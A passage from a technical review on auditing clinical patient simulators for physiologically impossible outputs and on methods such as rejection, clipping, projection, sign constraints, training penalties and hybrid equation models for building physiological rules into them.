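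The checker needs testing too. An auditor can plant errors in real records, such as an oxygen saturation of 104% or a drug level that rises without a dose, and count how many the checker finds. The auditor can also run it on unaltered records from patients with unusual physiology, such as those on dialysis, to see how often it raises a false alarm.

### Values, steps and trajectories

Suppose a simulator tracks 20 variables for 96 hours, and each value has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule. One trajectory contains 20 × 96 = 1,920 values. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

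1 − 0.999¹⁹²⁰ = 85%.

The same simulator therefore breaks a rule in 0.1% of values, 2% of hourly steps and 85% of trajectories. A developer could truthfully report any of these three rates. The rate per value would have to fall to about one in 190,000 for 99% of trajectories to be free of violations.

Errors are rarely independent. A simulated potassium level that drifts out of range tends to stay there, because the model computes each step from the previous one. If violations came in runs of 24 hours, the same 0.1% of values would affect only about 8% of trajectories. In the extreme case, one trajectory in 1,000 could have every value wrong and the rest could have no errors. The rate per value is therefore a poor guide to the rate per trajectory, and an audit has to count both.

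For hard rules, it makes sense to report the share of trajectories that contain a violation, because one impossible value makes everything simulated after it unreliable. The share of values that break a rule is more useful for finding the fault, because it can show that most violations come from one variable.

Trajectories also need comparable lengths. A simulator that sends patients home early has fewer hours in which to break a rule.

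### Comparing with real patients

Real patient records also break physiological rules, so a check of simulated trajectories should compare them with records from real patients who match the simulated ones in starting condition and length of follow-up. It should process both sets of records the same way.

Yang and colleagues checked their real data and the output of several record generators against three equations. The table shows the average mismatch for the real records and for two of the generators.

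| Equation | Real records | VAE | IGE-TabDDPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| pH from bicarbonate and pCO₂ | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.087 |
| Base excess from bicarbonate and pH (mmol/L) | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Oxygen saturation from oxygen pressure (percentage points) | 2.72 | 2.19 | 2.23 |

The generated records were more consistent with two of the three equations than the real records were. This can happen when a generator learns the average relation between the variables and leaves out the noise. Some of that noise is measurement error, which a simulation doesn't need to reproduce, but some may be real variation between patients, such as the effect of temperature on oxygen saturation.

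An overall violation rate can hide failures in the sickest patients. Suppose a simulator breaks rules in 0.05% of values for 900 stable patients and in 1% of values for 100 patients in shock. The overall rate is about 0.15%, but the rate is 20 times as high for the patients in shock, with whom doctors most need help. The auditor should group patients by their severity at the start. Grouping them by their later simulated condition would favour a simulator in which nearly everyone recovers, because few patients would remain in the severe group.

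Splitting violations by horizon means counting them separately for the first hour, the sixth, the twenty-fourth and so on. A constant rate suggests errors in single steps, while a rising rate suggests that the simulator is drifting into states it cannot handle.

### An audit with fewer violations than reality

In *EHR2Path*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) audited a simulator that covers the emergency department, the hospital ward and intensive care. The simulator is a small language model that reads a patient's record as text and writes the next hour's entries. They trained it on MIMIC-IV and ran 500 simulations for each task, forecasting vital signs, laboratory values and drugs up to 24 hours ahead.

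One study flagged generated values outside the 1st to 99th percentile range for each variable in MIMIC data, and changes between consecutive readings that exceeded the 99th percentile of real changes. It also checked the order of the three blood pressures (systolic, mean and diastolic). For drugs, it flagged forecasts in which the number of times treatments switched on or off exceeded the 99th percentile.

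| Data | Test | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vital signs | Outside percentile range | 0.47% | 1.07% |
| Emergency vital signs | Outlying jump | 0.39% | 1.08% |
| Emergency vital signs | Inconsistent blood pressures | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Intensive-care vital signs | Outside percentile range | 0.28% | 1.69% |
| Intensive-care vital signs | Outlying jump | 0.08% | 0.98% |
| Intensive-care vital signs | Inconsistent blood pressures | 0.00% | 0.17% |
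| Intensive-care drugs and fluids | Unusually many switches | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Hospital drugs | Unusually many switches | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Hospital laboratory values | Outside percentile range | 0.23% | 1.55% |
| Hospital laboratory values | Outlying jump | 2.69% | 4.58% |

Pellegrini and colleagues conclude that the generated trajectories remain plausible and behave much like real data. The blood pressure results support this, because the generated data never broke the order of the pressures, which is close to a hard rule. However, even if none of the 500 intensive-care simulations contained such an error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% of trajectories.

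The percentile results are less clearly good, because a simulator in which no patient ever deteriorated would score even better on both tests. By definition, 2% of the values used to set the range lie outside it, so a perfect simulator would also produce some values outside it. In intensive care, the simulator should have matched the comparison records, where 1.69% of values were outside the range, but it produced extreme values only a sixth as often and large jumps only a twelfth as often.

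This pattern suggests over-smoothing, in which simulated patients stay closer to the average than real ones do. In two of the researchers' examples, the simulator often forecast the right direction for creatinine and urea, which both rise when the kidneys fail, but it could underestimate sharp changes.

The program's sampling settings probably contribute to the smoothness. At each step, the program keeps only the most likely options that together hold 80% of the probability. It also raises the probability of the most likely option. A blood pressure collapse with a 5% chance may then never appear, even if the underlying model estimated that chance correctly. Repeating the audit without these settings would show how much of the smoothness comes from them.

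The simulator also produced too few deaths. In a test on intensive-care patients, half of whom died within 24 hours, it predicted death for only 16% of those who died. This is weaker evidence, because even a perfect simulator would show a patient with a 30% risk dying in only 30% of rollouts. When the researchers fine-tuned a version to directly predict death within 24 hours, it detected 72% of the deaths, so the records contained useful warning signs.

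Simulated trajectories could also contain fewer extreme values than real ones for a harmless reason, because some of the real outliers must be measurement errors, which a simulator should omit. Telling the two explanations apart would require examining the real outliers and estimating how many were genuine.

The generated data had a higher rate than the real data only for intensive-care drugs and fluids. If all 500 forecasts entered the comparison, the difference is about ten forecasts against five, which could easily be chance. For laboratory values, the threshold for an outlying jump was set so that about 1% of real changes would exceed it, but 4.58% did. The threshold may have come from records unlike those in the comparison.

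The percentile tests don't check whether a trajectory is possible. A heart rate outside the central 98% is unusual, but some of the patients used to set the percentiles had such heart rates. A heart rate of 80 falls inside the range even when the patient died an hour earlier, which makes it impossible. An audit for clinical hallucination also has to test hard rules, such as conservation of drug mass, which a trajectory can break while every value looks ordinary.

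A more direct test of smoothness checks whether the predicted ranges are wide enough. About 80% of real values should fall inside an 80% prediction interval. For the intensive-care simulator that Li and colleagues built, only 65.5% did at 72 hours, averaged over 14 variables. After they adjusted the probabilities using data from separate patients, the figure rose to 81.4%, so ranges that are too narrow can sometimes be corrected without retraining the model.

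### How errors accumulate

Even a simulator that breaks no rules can drift away from the patient. A crude model of the error in a simulated blood pressure is

errorₜ₊₁ = a × errorₜ + b,

where b is the fresh error in each step and a is the share of the old error that carries over. Suppose b is 2 mmHg per hour, always in the same direction. If a is 0.5, the error levels off at 4 mmHg. If a is 0.9, it reaches 18 mmHg after a day and levels off at 20. If a is 1, it reaches 48 mmHg after a day, and if a is 1.05, it reaches 89.

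All four simulators have an error of 2 mmHg when they predict one hour ahead from real data, but they differ in how well they have learned the body's feedback. A test that restarts from real measurements at every step cannot reveal this difference.

*EHRWorld* compares next-step prediction with full-trajectory prediction. Its dataset contains 110,513 hospital stays and about 17.5 million events from MIMIC-IV, with 579 stays held back for evaluation. At each step, the simulator receives the orders that hospital staff actually placed, predicts the result of every medical test, and adds every treatment to the patient's history. That history contains the real earlier results in next-step prediction and the simulator's own predicted results in full-trajectory prediction.

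The researchers trained three versions of the model, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and compared them with general language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. The main score for numerical predictions is the share that fall within 25% of the real value. The other scores use F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

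| Score | EHRWorld-14B: next step | Full trajectory | Retained | GPT-5.2: next step | Full trajectory | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers within 25% | 0.806 | 0.716 | 88.8% | 0.789 | 0.674 | 85.4% |
| Normal or abnormal (F1) | 0.784 | 0.667 | 85.1% | 0.741 | 0.627 | 84.6% |
| Results in words (F1) | 0.928 | 0.913 | 98.4% | 0.620 | 0.553 | 89.2% |
| Average of the three | 0.839 | 0.765 | 91.2% | 0.717 | 0.618 | 86.2% |

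The *retention rate* is the full-trajectory score divided by the next-step score. The rates in the table are recalculated from the scores because several rates printed in *EHRWorld* don't match its scores. For example, it prints 92.6% for EHRWorld-14B's average, but the scores give 91.2%. It prints 86.2% for GPT-5.2's results in words, but the scores give 89.2%.

EHRWorld-14B's lead over GPT-5.2 in predicting numerical values grew from 1.7 percentage points for the next step to 4.2 over full trajectories, so training on patient histories reduced drift. Size alone helped much less. Over full trajectories, a general model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.645 and a related one with 235 billion scored 0.647, while the smallest EHRWorld model, with 4 billion, scored 0.703. But in classifying values as normal or abnormal, EHRWorld-14B retained hardly more of its accuracy than GPT-5.2 did.

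A bad simulator can have a high retention rate. A program that always predicted the average value for each test would ignore the history, so it would score the same in both settings and retain 100%. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the scores themselves.

These scores measure how far predictions drift from the patient's real values, not whether they break physiological rules. If a patient's real blood pH is 7.4 and the simulator predicts 8.5, the prediction counts as a success because it is within 15%, although nobody is known to have survived a pH that high. Predicting a heart rate of 100 when the real one is 75 counts as a failure, although the patient could easily have had that heart rate. For sodium, the 25% margin around a normal 140 mmol/L runs from 105 to 175, which covers almost every patient.

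The test is also easier than forecasting at the bedside. The simulator receives diagnoses that a language model extracted from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay, so its input from the first hour includes what they eventually found. The orders are further clues, since an order for potassium suggests that the patient's potassium is low.

The hints in the diagnoses and orders may help explain the results on sudden changes. The researchers separately scored readings that differed from the previous one by more than half. Repeating the previous real reading would miss the 25% margin every time, yet EHRWorld-14B's score fell only from 71.6% to 69.7% on these readings. This is good evidence that the simulator does more than predict no change, but not that it could have predicted these changes without the diagnoses and orders.

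The dataset also leaves out stays above the 90th percentile for length or for the number of laboratory tests, cultures or drug doses, the stays in which errors have the most time to accumulate. The researchers acknowledge that errors can still spread through long rollouts, and they did not test whether the simulator helps anyone choose a treatment.

### Whole groups of patients

A simulator's event rates can drift from the real ones even when every value stays in range. In Li and colleagues' 14-day rollouts, the average length of stay was close to the real one, but other figures were less accurate.

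| Over 14 days | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who left intensive care alive | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| Patients who died in intensive care | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Patients who started circulatory support | 42.7% | 27.3% |
| Patient-hours on both breathing and circulatory support | 0.63% | 1.16% |
| Average length of breathing support with a recorded end | 20.6 hours | 38.7 hours |
| Episodes of breathing support without a recorded end | 40.0% | 10.6% |

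The simulated patients died too rarely and needed circulatory and breathing support too rarely, which fits the over-smoothing in the previous audit. The variance between patients in how often circulatory support began was also too low, at about a quarter of the real variance, but for breathing support it was nearly right.

Hourly totals hid some of these errors. If a simulation has too many episodes of support but each is too short, the number of patients on support at a given hour can still be accurate. The simulator's hourly proportions were off by 1.58% on average, but a much simpler statistical model with five patient states was off by 1.24%. Matching hourly totals is therefore an easy test for a simulator that tracks 64 variables.

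Li and colleagues compared how often each type of event occurred in simulated and real histories, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap. The distance grew by 0.038 each time they doubled the number of simulated events, or by about 0.30 from 1 event to 256.

An audit would find few rule violations in this simulator because its design prevents many of them. The program can't start organ support that is already on or stop support that is already off. It also predicts which of ten ranges a value falls into, using ranges drawn from real measurements. This prevents absurd numbers, but the top range for potassium may include both a patient at 6 mmol/L and one at 9.

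### Records that match no real patient

Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, define hallucination differently. They count a synthetic record as a hallucination if no such record exists in the population the training data came from. Some of these records are implausible, such as a woman with prostate cancer. Others are plausible but absent from the population, such as a man with breast cancer when no man in that population has it.

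The researchers used 12 large health datasets as populations and created 6,354 versions of them with different sets of variables. They trained seven types of generator on 10,000 records from each version, then used each trained generator to produce ten synthetic datasets. The share of hallucinated records ranged from 0.3% to 100%, with a median of 99.1%, and rose with the complexity of the data.

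The rate is this high mostly because possible combinations far outnumber patient records. Twenty variables with five possible values each allow about 95 trillion combinations, while the largest of the 12 populations had about 4 million records. A new patient at one of these hospitals would probably also count as a hallucination. The measure therefore cannot be used as a violation rate, since it counts both the woman with prostate cancer and an ordinary new patient as hallucinations.

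Pilgram and colleagues also trained models on the synthetic records to predict patients' outcomes, then tested them on real records. For most generators, the hallucination rate had no detectable effect on accuracy. Where it did, the largest estimated effect was a drop of 0.0002 in the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

This is reassuring for synthetic training data but not for simulators. A prediction model learns from thousands of records, so a few absurd ones barely change the overall pattern. A doctor using a simulator may compare treatments on only a handful of rollouts, and one absurd state can ruin any of them.

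### What experts can see

Some errors are hard to express as rules, especially in images. In a typical realism test, radiologists look at an unlabeled mix of real and generated scans and say which are which. The generated scans pass if the radiologists are right about half the time.

Such a test can reveal faults that no list of numerical limits would catch, such as a blood vessel that leads nowhere or a tumour that passes through bone without damaging it. If the radiologists also mark what made a scan look simulated, developers can look for the same fault elsewhere.

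Asking radiologists to tell real scans from generated ones is a poor way to find occasional errors. Suppose a radiologist judges 50 real and 50 generated scans, and five of the generated ones contain an obvious fault. The radiologist recognises those five and guesses the other 95, which gives about 52 or 53 correct answers. Pure guessing would usually give between 40 and 60, so a simulator that puts an obvious fault in one scan in ten could pass.

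Judging scans one at a time also hides errors in progression. When the TaDiff model made a brain tumour expand within three days, the later scan could have come from a real patient at a later date. Only comparing it with the earlier scan and checking the dates reveals the error. A single scan cannot show whether the simulator makes tumours shrink too often or gets the direction of a drug's effect wrong.

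Experts can judge trajectories instead. Yang and colleagues asked four clinicians to rate generated trajectories for ten scenarios, such as acute kidney injury or a sudden fall in blood oxygen, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.10 for clinical plausibility, 4.20 for whether the trajectory was physiologically possible, and 3.68 for agreement with the requested scenario.

The clinicians often disagreed about whether a course was physiologically possible. Two of them gave the same score in only 38% of comparisons, the lowest agreement of the five questions. Their scores were within one point in 93% of comparisons, but that is easy to achieve when most scores are around 4. A question about possibility should have a definite answer, so the disagreement suggests that the clinicians were judging how typical the course looked. They also rated only generated courses, so there are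 no ratings of real patients to show whether 4.20 is high.

Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real trajectories from generated ones, and it detected differences that the clinicians' ratings do not reflect. It was right about 69% of the time (±19 percentage points) for the type of generator the clinicians rated, and 87% of the time for another type. Such a classifier can pick up small statistical differences across many variables, but its accuracy doesn't show whether those differences matter medically.

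Planted errors would make expert tests easier to interpret, as they do for automated checks. An auditor could put a series of real scans in reverse order and mix it in with the generated series. If the experts don't notice that a tumour is developing backwards, their approval of a generated series is no evidence that its progression is realistic.

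## Building the rules into the model

Developers can correct the simulator's output to remove physiological violations, train the simulator to avoid them, or give it equations that cannot produce them.

### Rejecting bad rollouts

The simplest method is to check each finished rollout, discard it if it breaks a hard rule, and run the simulator again. The remaining rollouts all lie in the admissible set A, and their probabilities keep the same proportions as before:

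p(rollout | A) = p(rollout) / p(A).

If one admissible course was twice as likely as another, it still is.

Rejecting whole rollouts takes extra computing time, because the program needs 1/p(A) runs on average for each rollout it keeps. In the audit example, where one value in a thousand was faulty, only 15% of the simulator's four-day rollouts passed, so it would need about seven runs for each one kept. Redrawing only the faulty hour takes much less time, since only 2% of hours fail, but it gives a different distribution because early states that tend to lead to violations stay as common as before, whereas rejecting whole rollouts makes them rarer.

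Some generators break the rules too often for rejection to work. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, tested generators of tabular data against simple background rules, for example that a patient's maximum haemoglobin cannot be lower than the minimum. In 13 of 25 scenarios, more than half of the generated records broke a rule, and in five, all of them did.

Rejection can also make a treatment look safer than it is. Suppose 30 of 100 simulated patients die under a treatment. The model is least reliable in extreme states, so 12 of those 30 rollouts contain an impossible value, compared with 4 of the 70 in which the patient survives. After rejection, 18 of the remaining 84 patients die, so the death rate drops from 30% to 21%. Rejection therefore suits simulators that rarely break rules, and developers should report the share of discarded rollouts separately for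 each treatment and outcome.

### Clipping, and the fault it can hide

Clipping replaces a value outside a range with the nearest limit:

x′ = min(max(x, lower limit), upper limit).

Building a range limit for each variable into the model adds almost no computation and guarantees that every value stays in its range. The values can still contradict each other, though. For example, the model can produce a mean blood pressure of 95 mmHg alongside a systolic pressure of 90.

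Clipping can also hide a fault from an audit. Suppose a patient's true oxygen saturation would stay at 94% on a ventilator, but a faulty simulator adds one percentage point every hour. Without clipping, the simulated saturation reaches 100% after six hours and 106% after twelve, so developers auditing the hourly values find six impossible ones and know that something is wrong. Clipping holds the saturation at 100% from the sixth hour on, so the audit finds no violations and the patient seems to be doing very well on the ventilator.

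Counting the values exactly at the limit would not reveal this fault, because many real patients on oxygen have a saturation of 100%. The program has to log each value before correcting it. In this case the log would contain six corrections of one percentage point, all in the same direction. An audit should report the violation rate both before and after correction.

Clipping is reasonable for tiny excesses, such as a saturation of 100.02% caused by rounding. Anything larger deserves an explanation first.

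### Projection onto the nearest admissible state

Projection extends clipping to rules that join several variables. It replaces a state x with the closest state that satisfies all the rules:

x′ = the y in A that minimises ‖y − x‖².

For a systolic pressure of 90 and a mean of 95, the closest admissible pair is 92.5 and 92.5.

The definition of "closest" can change the corrected patient's diagnosis. Suppose the model produces an impossible patient with a pH of 7.40, a bicarbonate of 10 mmol/L and a pCO₂ of 40 mmHg. If the program works with the logarithms of bicarbonate and pCO₂, the Henderson-Hasselbalch equation becomes linear, and projection spreads the mismatch equally over the three variables. The result is a pH of 7.27, a bicarbonate of 13.4 and a pCO₂ of 30, which describes an acidotic patient who is breathing harder in the usual way. If the program instead penalizes changes in pH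 heavily, it keeps the pH at 7.40 and moves bicarbonate to 15.5 and pCO₂ to 26, which describes a patient with a second problem besides the acidosis.

*Constraint layers* perform a similar correction inside a neural network. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) describes a layer for linear rules that goes through the variables in a chosen order and changes each as little as possible to make it agree with those already fixed. Developers can add the layer during training or afterwards, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025). Stoian and Giunchiglia extended the idea to rules containing "or" and "if". Their layer removed every violation, and prediction models trained on the corrected records were more accurate, with F1 scores up to 21.4% higher. These tests used single records, so they do not show what happens when each correction feeds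 into the next step.

Rules with "or" can split the permitted values into separate regions. For example, a rule might allow a heart rate of 0, for a stopped heart, or of at least 20. Projection moves a simulated heart rate of 9 to 0 and one of 11 to 20, so a difference of two beats per minute, well within the model's error, determines whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. Redrawing the step is safer than projecting it in such cases.

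### ADMIT: projection during a rollout

ADMIT, the simulator that Han and colleagues built, applies projection between steps, so each correction influences everything that follows. It uses a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. ADMIT describes the patient with a latent state z of 16 numbers. Before the rollout continues, it adjusts z to bring the patient's drug exposure, the amount of drug left in the body, below a chosen limit:

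z ← z − [Ĉ(z) − Cmax]₊ × ∇Ĉ(z) / (‖∇Ĉ(z)‖² + ε).

Here Ĉ(z) is the exposure calculated from the latent state, and Cmax is the limit. The bracketed term is the excess over the limit, or zero if there is none. The gradient ∇Ĉ(z) points in the direction in which exposure rises fastest, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If exposure rose linearly with z, one adjustment would remove almost exactly the excess. When the relation is curved, several adjustments are needed. Suppose z is a single number, Ĉ(z) = z², the limit is 3 and z starts at 2. The exposure is 4, the excess is 1 and the slope is 4, so z moves to 1.75 and the exposure falls to 3.06. A second adjustment brings the exposure to 3.0003, still slightly above the limit.

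Han and colleagues used three adjustments per step on 512 simulated patients who received treatment throughout, with an exposure limit of 3. The share of states above the limit fell from 89.6% to 1.0% when the simulator's treatment-persistence parameter was 0.9, but only from 92.8% to 27.7% when it was zero. They ran each setting once and do not explain the difference. A developer who had tested only the first setting would have thought the method removed nearly all violations, so the program needs to check for any that remain after every projection.

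They also warn that projection changes the distribution being simulated. The model no longer predicts what it learned would follow from a treatment, and the unchanged dosing plan may itself imply an exposure above the limit. Arithmetic from another of their experiments illustrates the problem. There, 78% of the drug remained after each step, so a dose of 1 at every step leads to an exposure of

1 / (1 − 0.78) = 4.5.

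Holding the exposure at 3 would mean that a third of the drug had vanished. The program would have broken conservation of mass to enforce a toxicity threshold that real patients can exceed.

The alternative in ADMIT is an *action gate*, which blocks doses that would take the exposure over the limit. This keeps the drug amounts consistent, but the simulated treatment plan then differs from the one the doctor asked about, and the program has to notify the doctor of the change.

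### Giving the model a rule as information

Developers can also supply physiological knowledge without enforcing it. In the tumour experiment mentioned earlier, Han and colleagues gave ADMIT a calculated drug exposure as an extra input. This improved its forecasts but shrank the predicted benefit of a higher dose. They trained it on 1,000 patients and forecast 12 steps for 300 others under three schedules with the same total dose: steady, higher at the start, or with a temporary reduction. The table shows averages over three training runs. The dose effect compares sustained doses of 0.6 and 0.2.

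| Exposure input | Error in tumour volume | Error in the effect of the temporary reduction | Predicted dose effect as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.081 | 0.96 |
| Clearance too fast (60% of the drug remains per step) | 0.56 | 0.061 | 0.89 |
| Correct clearance (78% remains) | 0.50 | 0.064 | 0.84 |
| Clearance too slow (90% remains) | 0.48 | 0.064 | 0.80 |
| Correct clearance, simpler recurrent network | 0.42 | 0.071 | 0.85 |

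Wrong clearance rates gave forecasts about as accurate as the right one did. Anyone choosing the rate by forecasting error would have picked the slowest, which was wrong and understated the dose effect the most.

Han and colleagues suggest that the model could already infer the exposure from the doses. A linear calculation on its internal summary recovered 96% of the variation in exposure without the extra input and 97% with it. The test was also easy, because the equation had the correct form and every patient had the same clearance, which is not the case in a hospital.

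They also added simulated outcomes to real intensive-care histories, so that the true treatment effects were known. ADMIT's error for the effect of continuous treatment was 0.488, compared with 0.804 for assuming no effect. However, its encoder could see later measurements, which makes the task easier, and this test did not use the exposure limit. They measured compliance with the limit in one experiment and treatment effects in others, so the results do not show whether projection makes the estimated effects more or less accurate.

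### Correcting the drug's effect instead of the patient's values

A simulator can get a drug's effect backwards while every value stays in range, and a limit on the values won't fix that. Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, apply projection to the effect itself. Their simulator, PhysioWorld, makes each prediction twice, once with the recorded doses and once with the doses set to zero. The difference is the model's estimate of what the drugs do. A list of 70 sign rules for 28 drugs gives each expected direction σ, which is +1 or −1, and the program corrects the estimate:

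corrected effect = σ × max(σ × estimated effect, 0).

If the model estimates that a vasopressor raises blood pressure by 6 mmHg, the correction leaves the estimate unchanged, but it changes an estimated fall of 4 mmHg to zero. The formula cannot determine the right size of the effect, so the researchers train the model with the correction in place, and the model learns the size from data.

The researchers compared four versions of the same network on nine vital signs from MIMIC-IV. The harder test used patients whose vasopressor doses were much higher or lower than those in the training data. For the last column, they set the doses of patients on vasopressors or sedatives to zero and checked whether the forecasts moved in the expected direction.

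| Where the sign rules act | Error on ordinary test patients | Error under unfamiliar vasopressor doses | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7.95 | 11.15 | 46% |
| Penalty during training | 7.90 | 11.10 | 55% |
| Clipping of the final forecast | 7.92 | 9.65 | 77% |
| Projection at every step | 7.95 | 9.42 | 86% |

All four versions did equally well on an ordinary test, so that test alone would not have shown the value of the rules. Under unfamiliar doses, clipping achieved most of the improvement over a single step. But clipping leaves the faulty latent state unchanged, so the fault carries into the next step. Over eight steps, the clipped version lost a quarter of its advantage over repeating the last measurement, while PhysioWorld's advantage fell only from 25.8% to 24.7%.

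The method requires one extra run of the network per step. The guarantee covers only signs as the program reads them from the latent state. The final forecasts can still differ, so agreement is 86% rather than 100%. When two active drugs push the same vital sign in opposite directions, the program imposes no rule. The method is a good choice when pharmacologists know the direction of an effect but not its size. However, the rules have no exceptions, so PhysioWorld would wrongly correct real reversals, such as the fall in blood pressure when epinephrine follows an alpha-blocker.

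### Penalties during training

Developers can instead make violations costly while the model learns:

loss = prediction error + λ × max(0, g)²,

where g is positive when the model breaks the rule and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This adds nothing to the cost of running the finished model, but it guarantees nothing either. Suppose noisy training data pull a saturation forecast towards 102%. The model then minimises (x − 102)² + λ(x − 100)². With λ = 1 the forecast settles at 101%, and with λ = 9 at 100.2%. It gets closer to 100% as λ grows but never reaches it, and a very large λ can distort everything else the model learns.

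Liu and colleagues used this penalty in *Physiologically Informed Deep Learning*, a framework for physiologically based pharmacokinetics, which models the body as organs linked by blood flow. One part of the framework generates virtual patients with a diffusion model. The rule is that the liver and heart together may not exceed 4% of body weight. With λ = 1, the share of virtual patients that broke the rule fell from 2.00% to 0.50%.

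The difference may be only a few patients. The researchers do not give the number generated, but if it was 200, four broke the rule without the penalty and one broke it with the penalty. The rule is also questionable. A newborn's liver alone makes up about 4% of body weight, and some diseases greatly enlarge an adult's. If 2% of the patients in the training data also exceeded the limit, the unconstrained model had the right rate, and the penalty removed patients it should have kept.

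Penalties are better suited to priors than to hard rules. For a prior, the penalty can apply to an average over many rollouts, such as the share of untreated tumours that shrink, so unusual individual courses remain possible. The penalty's weight still needs tuning against measured treatment effects. In the glucose experiments by Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues, a sign penalty corrected the drug responses but made the forecasts less accurate.

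### Guidance while a diffusion model samples

The many steps of a diffusion model give a program many chances to steer the result. In *guidance*, the developer defines an energy E that grows as the sample moves away from the rule. At each step the program subtracts its gradient from the direction the model would otherwise take:

guided direction = model's direction − γ × ∇E.

Guidance works with a model that is already trained, so developers can change the rules without retraining. But it only steers samples toward the rules. *Constrained Posterior Sampling* (Narasimhan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that guidance does not guarantee compliance even with simple convex rules, and that tuning the guidance weights becomes very hard when there are hundreds of rules.

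Their own method replaces the pull with a projection:

1. From the noisy sample, the model estimates the clean trajectory.
2. The program moves this estimate towards the nearest trajectory that satisfies the rules, gently at first and more strictly as the noise decreases.
3. It adds back the amount of noise that belongs to the next step, and the model continues from there.
4. After the last projection it adds no noise, so nothing disturbs the corrected values.

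Later steps can repair some of the unnatural shapes that projection creates. The final trajectory satisfies the rules if they are convex and the solver is suitable. The method has to solve an optimisation problem at every noise step. The researchers tested it on data such as share prices, traffic and air quality, so its effect on simulated treatment responses is unknown. It looks most useful for a trained diffusion model that has to satisfy many rules across a whole trajectory.

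Medical systems do not always use guidance when they run, even if their developers describe it. *ECG-WM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a patient's electrocardiogram, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, after a drug is given. (Chen and a co-author, Zhu, also wrote the survey that defines clinical hallucination.) The paper derives the guidance formula, but the finished model samples without it. Instead, the model receives as an input the output of equations that describe the waves of a normal heartbeat, and a penalty during training keeps the generated signal near that output.

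In 200 test cases, ECG-WM correctly predicted the direction of change in a diagnostic risk score 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a rival diffusion model. The equations suit regular rhythms, but the researchers acknowledge that the equations may not fit severe ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm without normal waves. A penalty that pulls such a signal towards a normal heartbeat would hide the danger that doctors worry about. The design does not automatically fall back on the data when the equations are wrong.

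### Variables that cannot break the rule

Some rules need no correction at all if the network predicts the right quantities. To keep the three blood pressures in order, the network can predict the diastolic pressure D and two unrestricted numbers, u and v. The program converts these into a non-negative pulse pressure P and a fraction f between 0 and 1:

P = ln(1 + eᵘ), f = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ),

systolic = D + P, mean = D + f × P.

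With D = 60, P = 30 and f = 0.4, the systolic pressure is 90 and the mean is 72. No values of u and v can put the mean above the systolic pressure or below the diastolic.

The same approach works for other hard rules. A network can predict bicarbonate and pCO₂ and leave the pH to the Henderson-Hasselbalch equation. For a drug, it can predict the fraction r that the body removes in each step, with r between 0 and 1:

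amount next = (1 − r) × amount now + dose.

The simulated body can then never gain drug from nowhere. To keep dead patients dead, the program stops sampling new states after death.

This method guarantees that the rule holds at every step and adds almost no computing time. However, errors move into the calculated variable. If the predicted pCO₂ is 10% too high, the pH comes out 0.04 too low. The formula chosen for a variable can also exclude real patients. The formula for P above always gives a value greater than zero, so it cannot represent a patient on a heart-lung machine with steady flow, for whom the program would need a separate setting. This method should still be the first choice for identities and physical bounds, provided that the variables refer to the same moment and measuring method.

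### Hybrid models

Hybrid models go further and let known equations carry part of the patient's dynamics. A common form is

ds/dt = m(s, x; β) + f(s, x; θ),

where s is the state and x the treatment. The mechanistic part m contains the known physiology, with parameters β such as insulin sensitivity. The network f, with learned weights θ, adds whatever the equations miss.

The sum does not inherit the guarantees of m. If the equations predict that a dose of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL and the network learns a correction of +50, the hybrid predicts a rise of 10. A network that adds its correction directly to a drug amount can create drug from nothing. The safer design lets the network change only rates, as in

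dA/dt = dose rate − k(s) × A, with k(s) ≥ 0,

where A is the amount of drug. The network can then make the kidneys faster or slower, but it cannot break the mass balance.

*Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024) compared models with different amounts of built-in physiology, from the full UVA/PADOVA equations to purely learned networks. The models forecast glucose for the 30 minutes after exercise, using 143 sessions from 78 people with type 1 diabetes. One hybrid, MNODE, kept only the list of which variables can influence which and learned the equations.

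The hybrids generally forecast glucose more accurately than the equations or the learned networks. The researchers then had each model predict which of three changes would give the highest average glucose, for example eating 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate. Most of the hybrids and learned networks did no better than guessing, which is wrong 67% of the time. In one case, MNODE predicted that eating would lower glucose, probably because people take insulin with their meals.

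Their remedy was to train on the known rankings as well as on the forecasts:

loss = (1 − α) × forecasting loss + α × ranking loss.

As α rose from zero, ranking errors fell sharply in all the hybrids and learned networks, and the hybrids' forecasts lost little accuracy over a wide range of α. This result is better than the one Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues' network achieved with the sign penalty, though for a much shorter forecast. The test questions were of the same four types as the training questions, so the improvement partly shows that the models learned what they were taught. But most models also improved on untrained combinations of insulin and carbohydrate.

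Known equations can also supply inputs to a network. *PhysioSeq2Seq* (Tran, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) starts with 300 virtual patients, each with different parameters in the same glucose equations. The program picks the virtual patient that best fits a person's last three hours of data, then passes ten of the virtual patient's internal quantities, such as insulin in the blood and carbohydrate in the gut, to a network. The network predicts all 48 five-minute steps at once, so errors in earlier steps do not feed into later ones.

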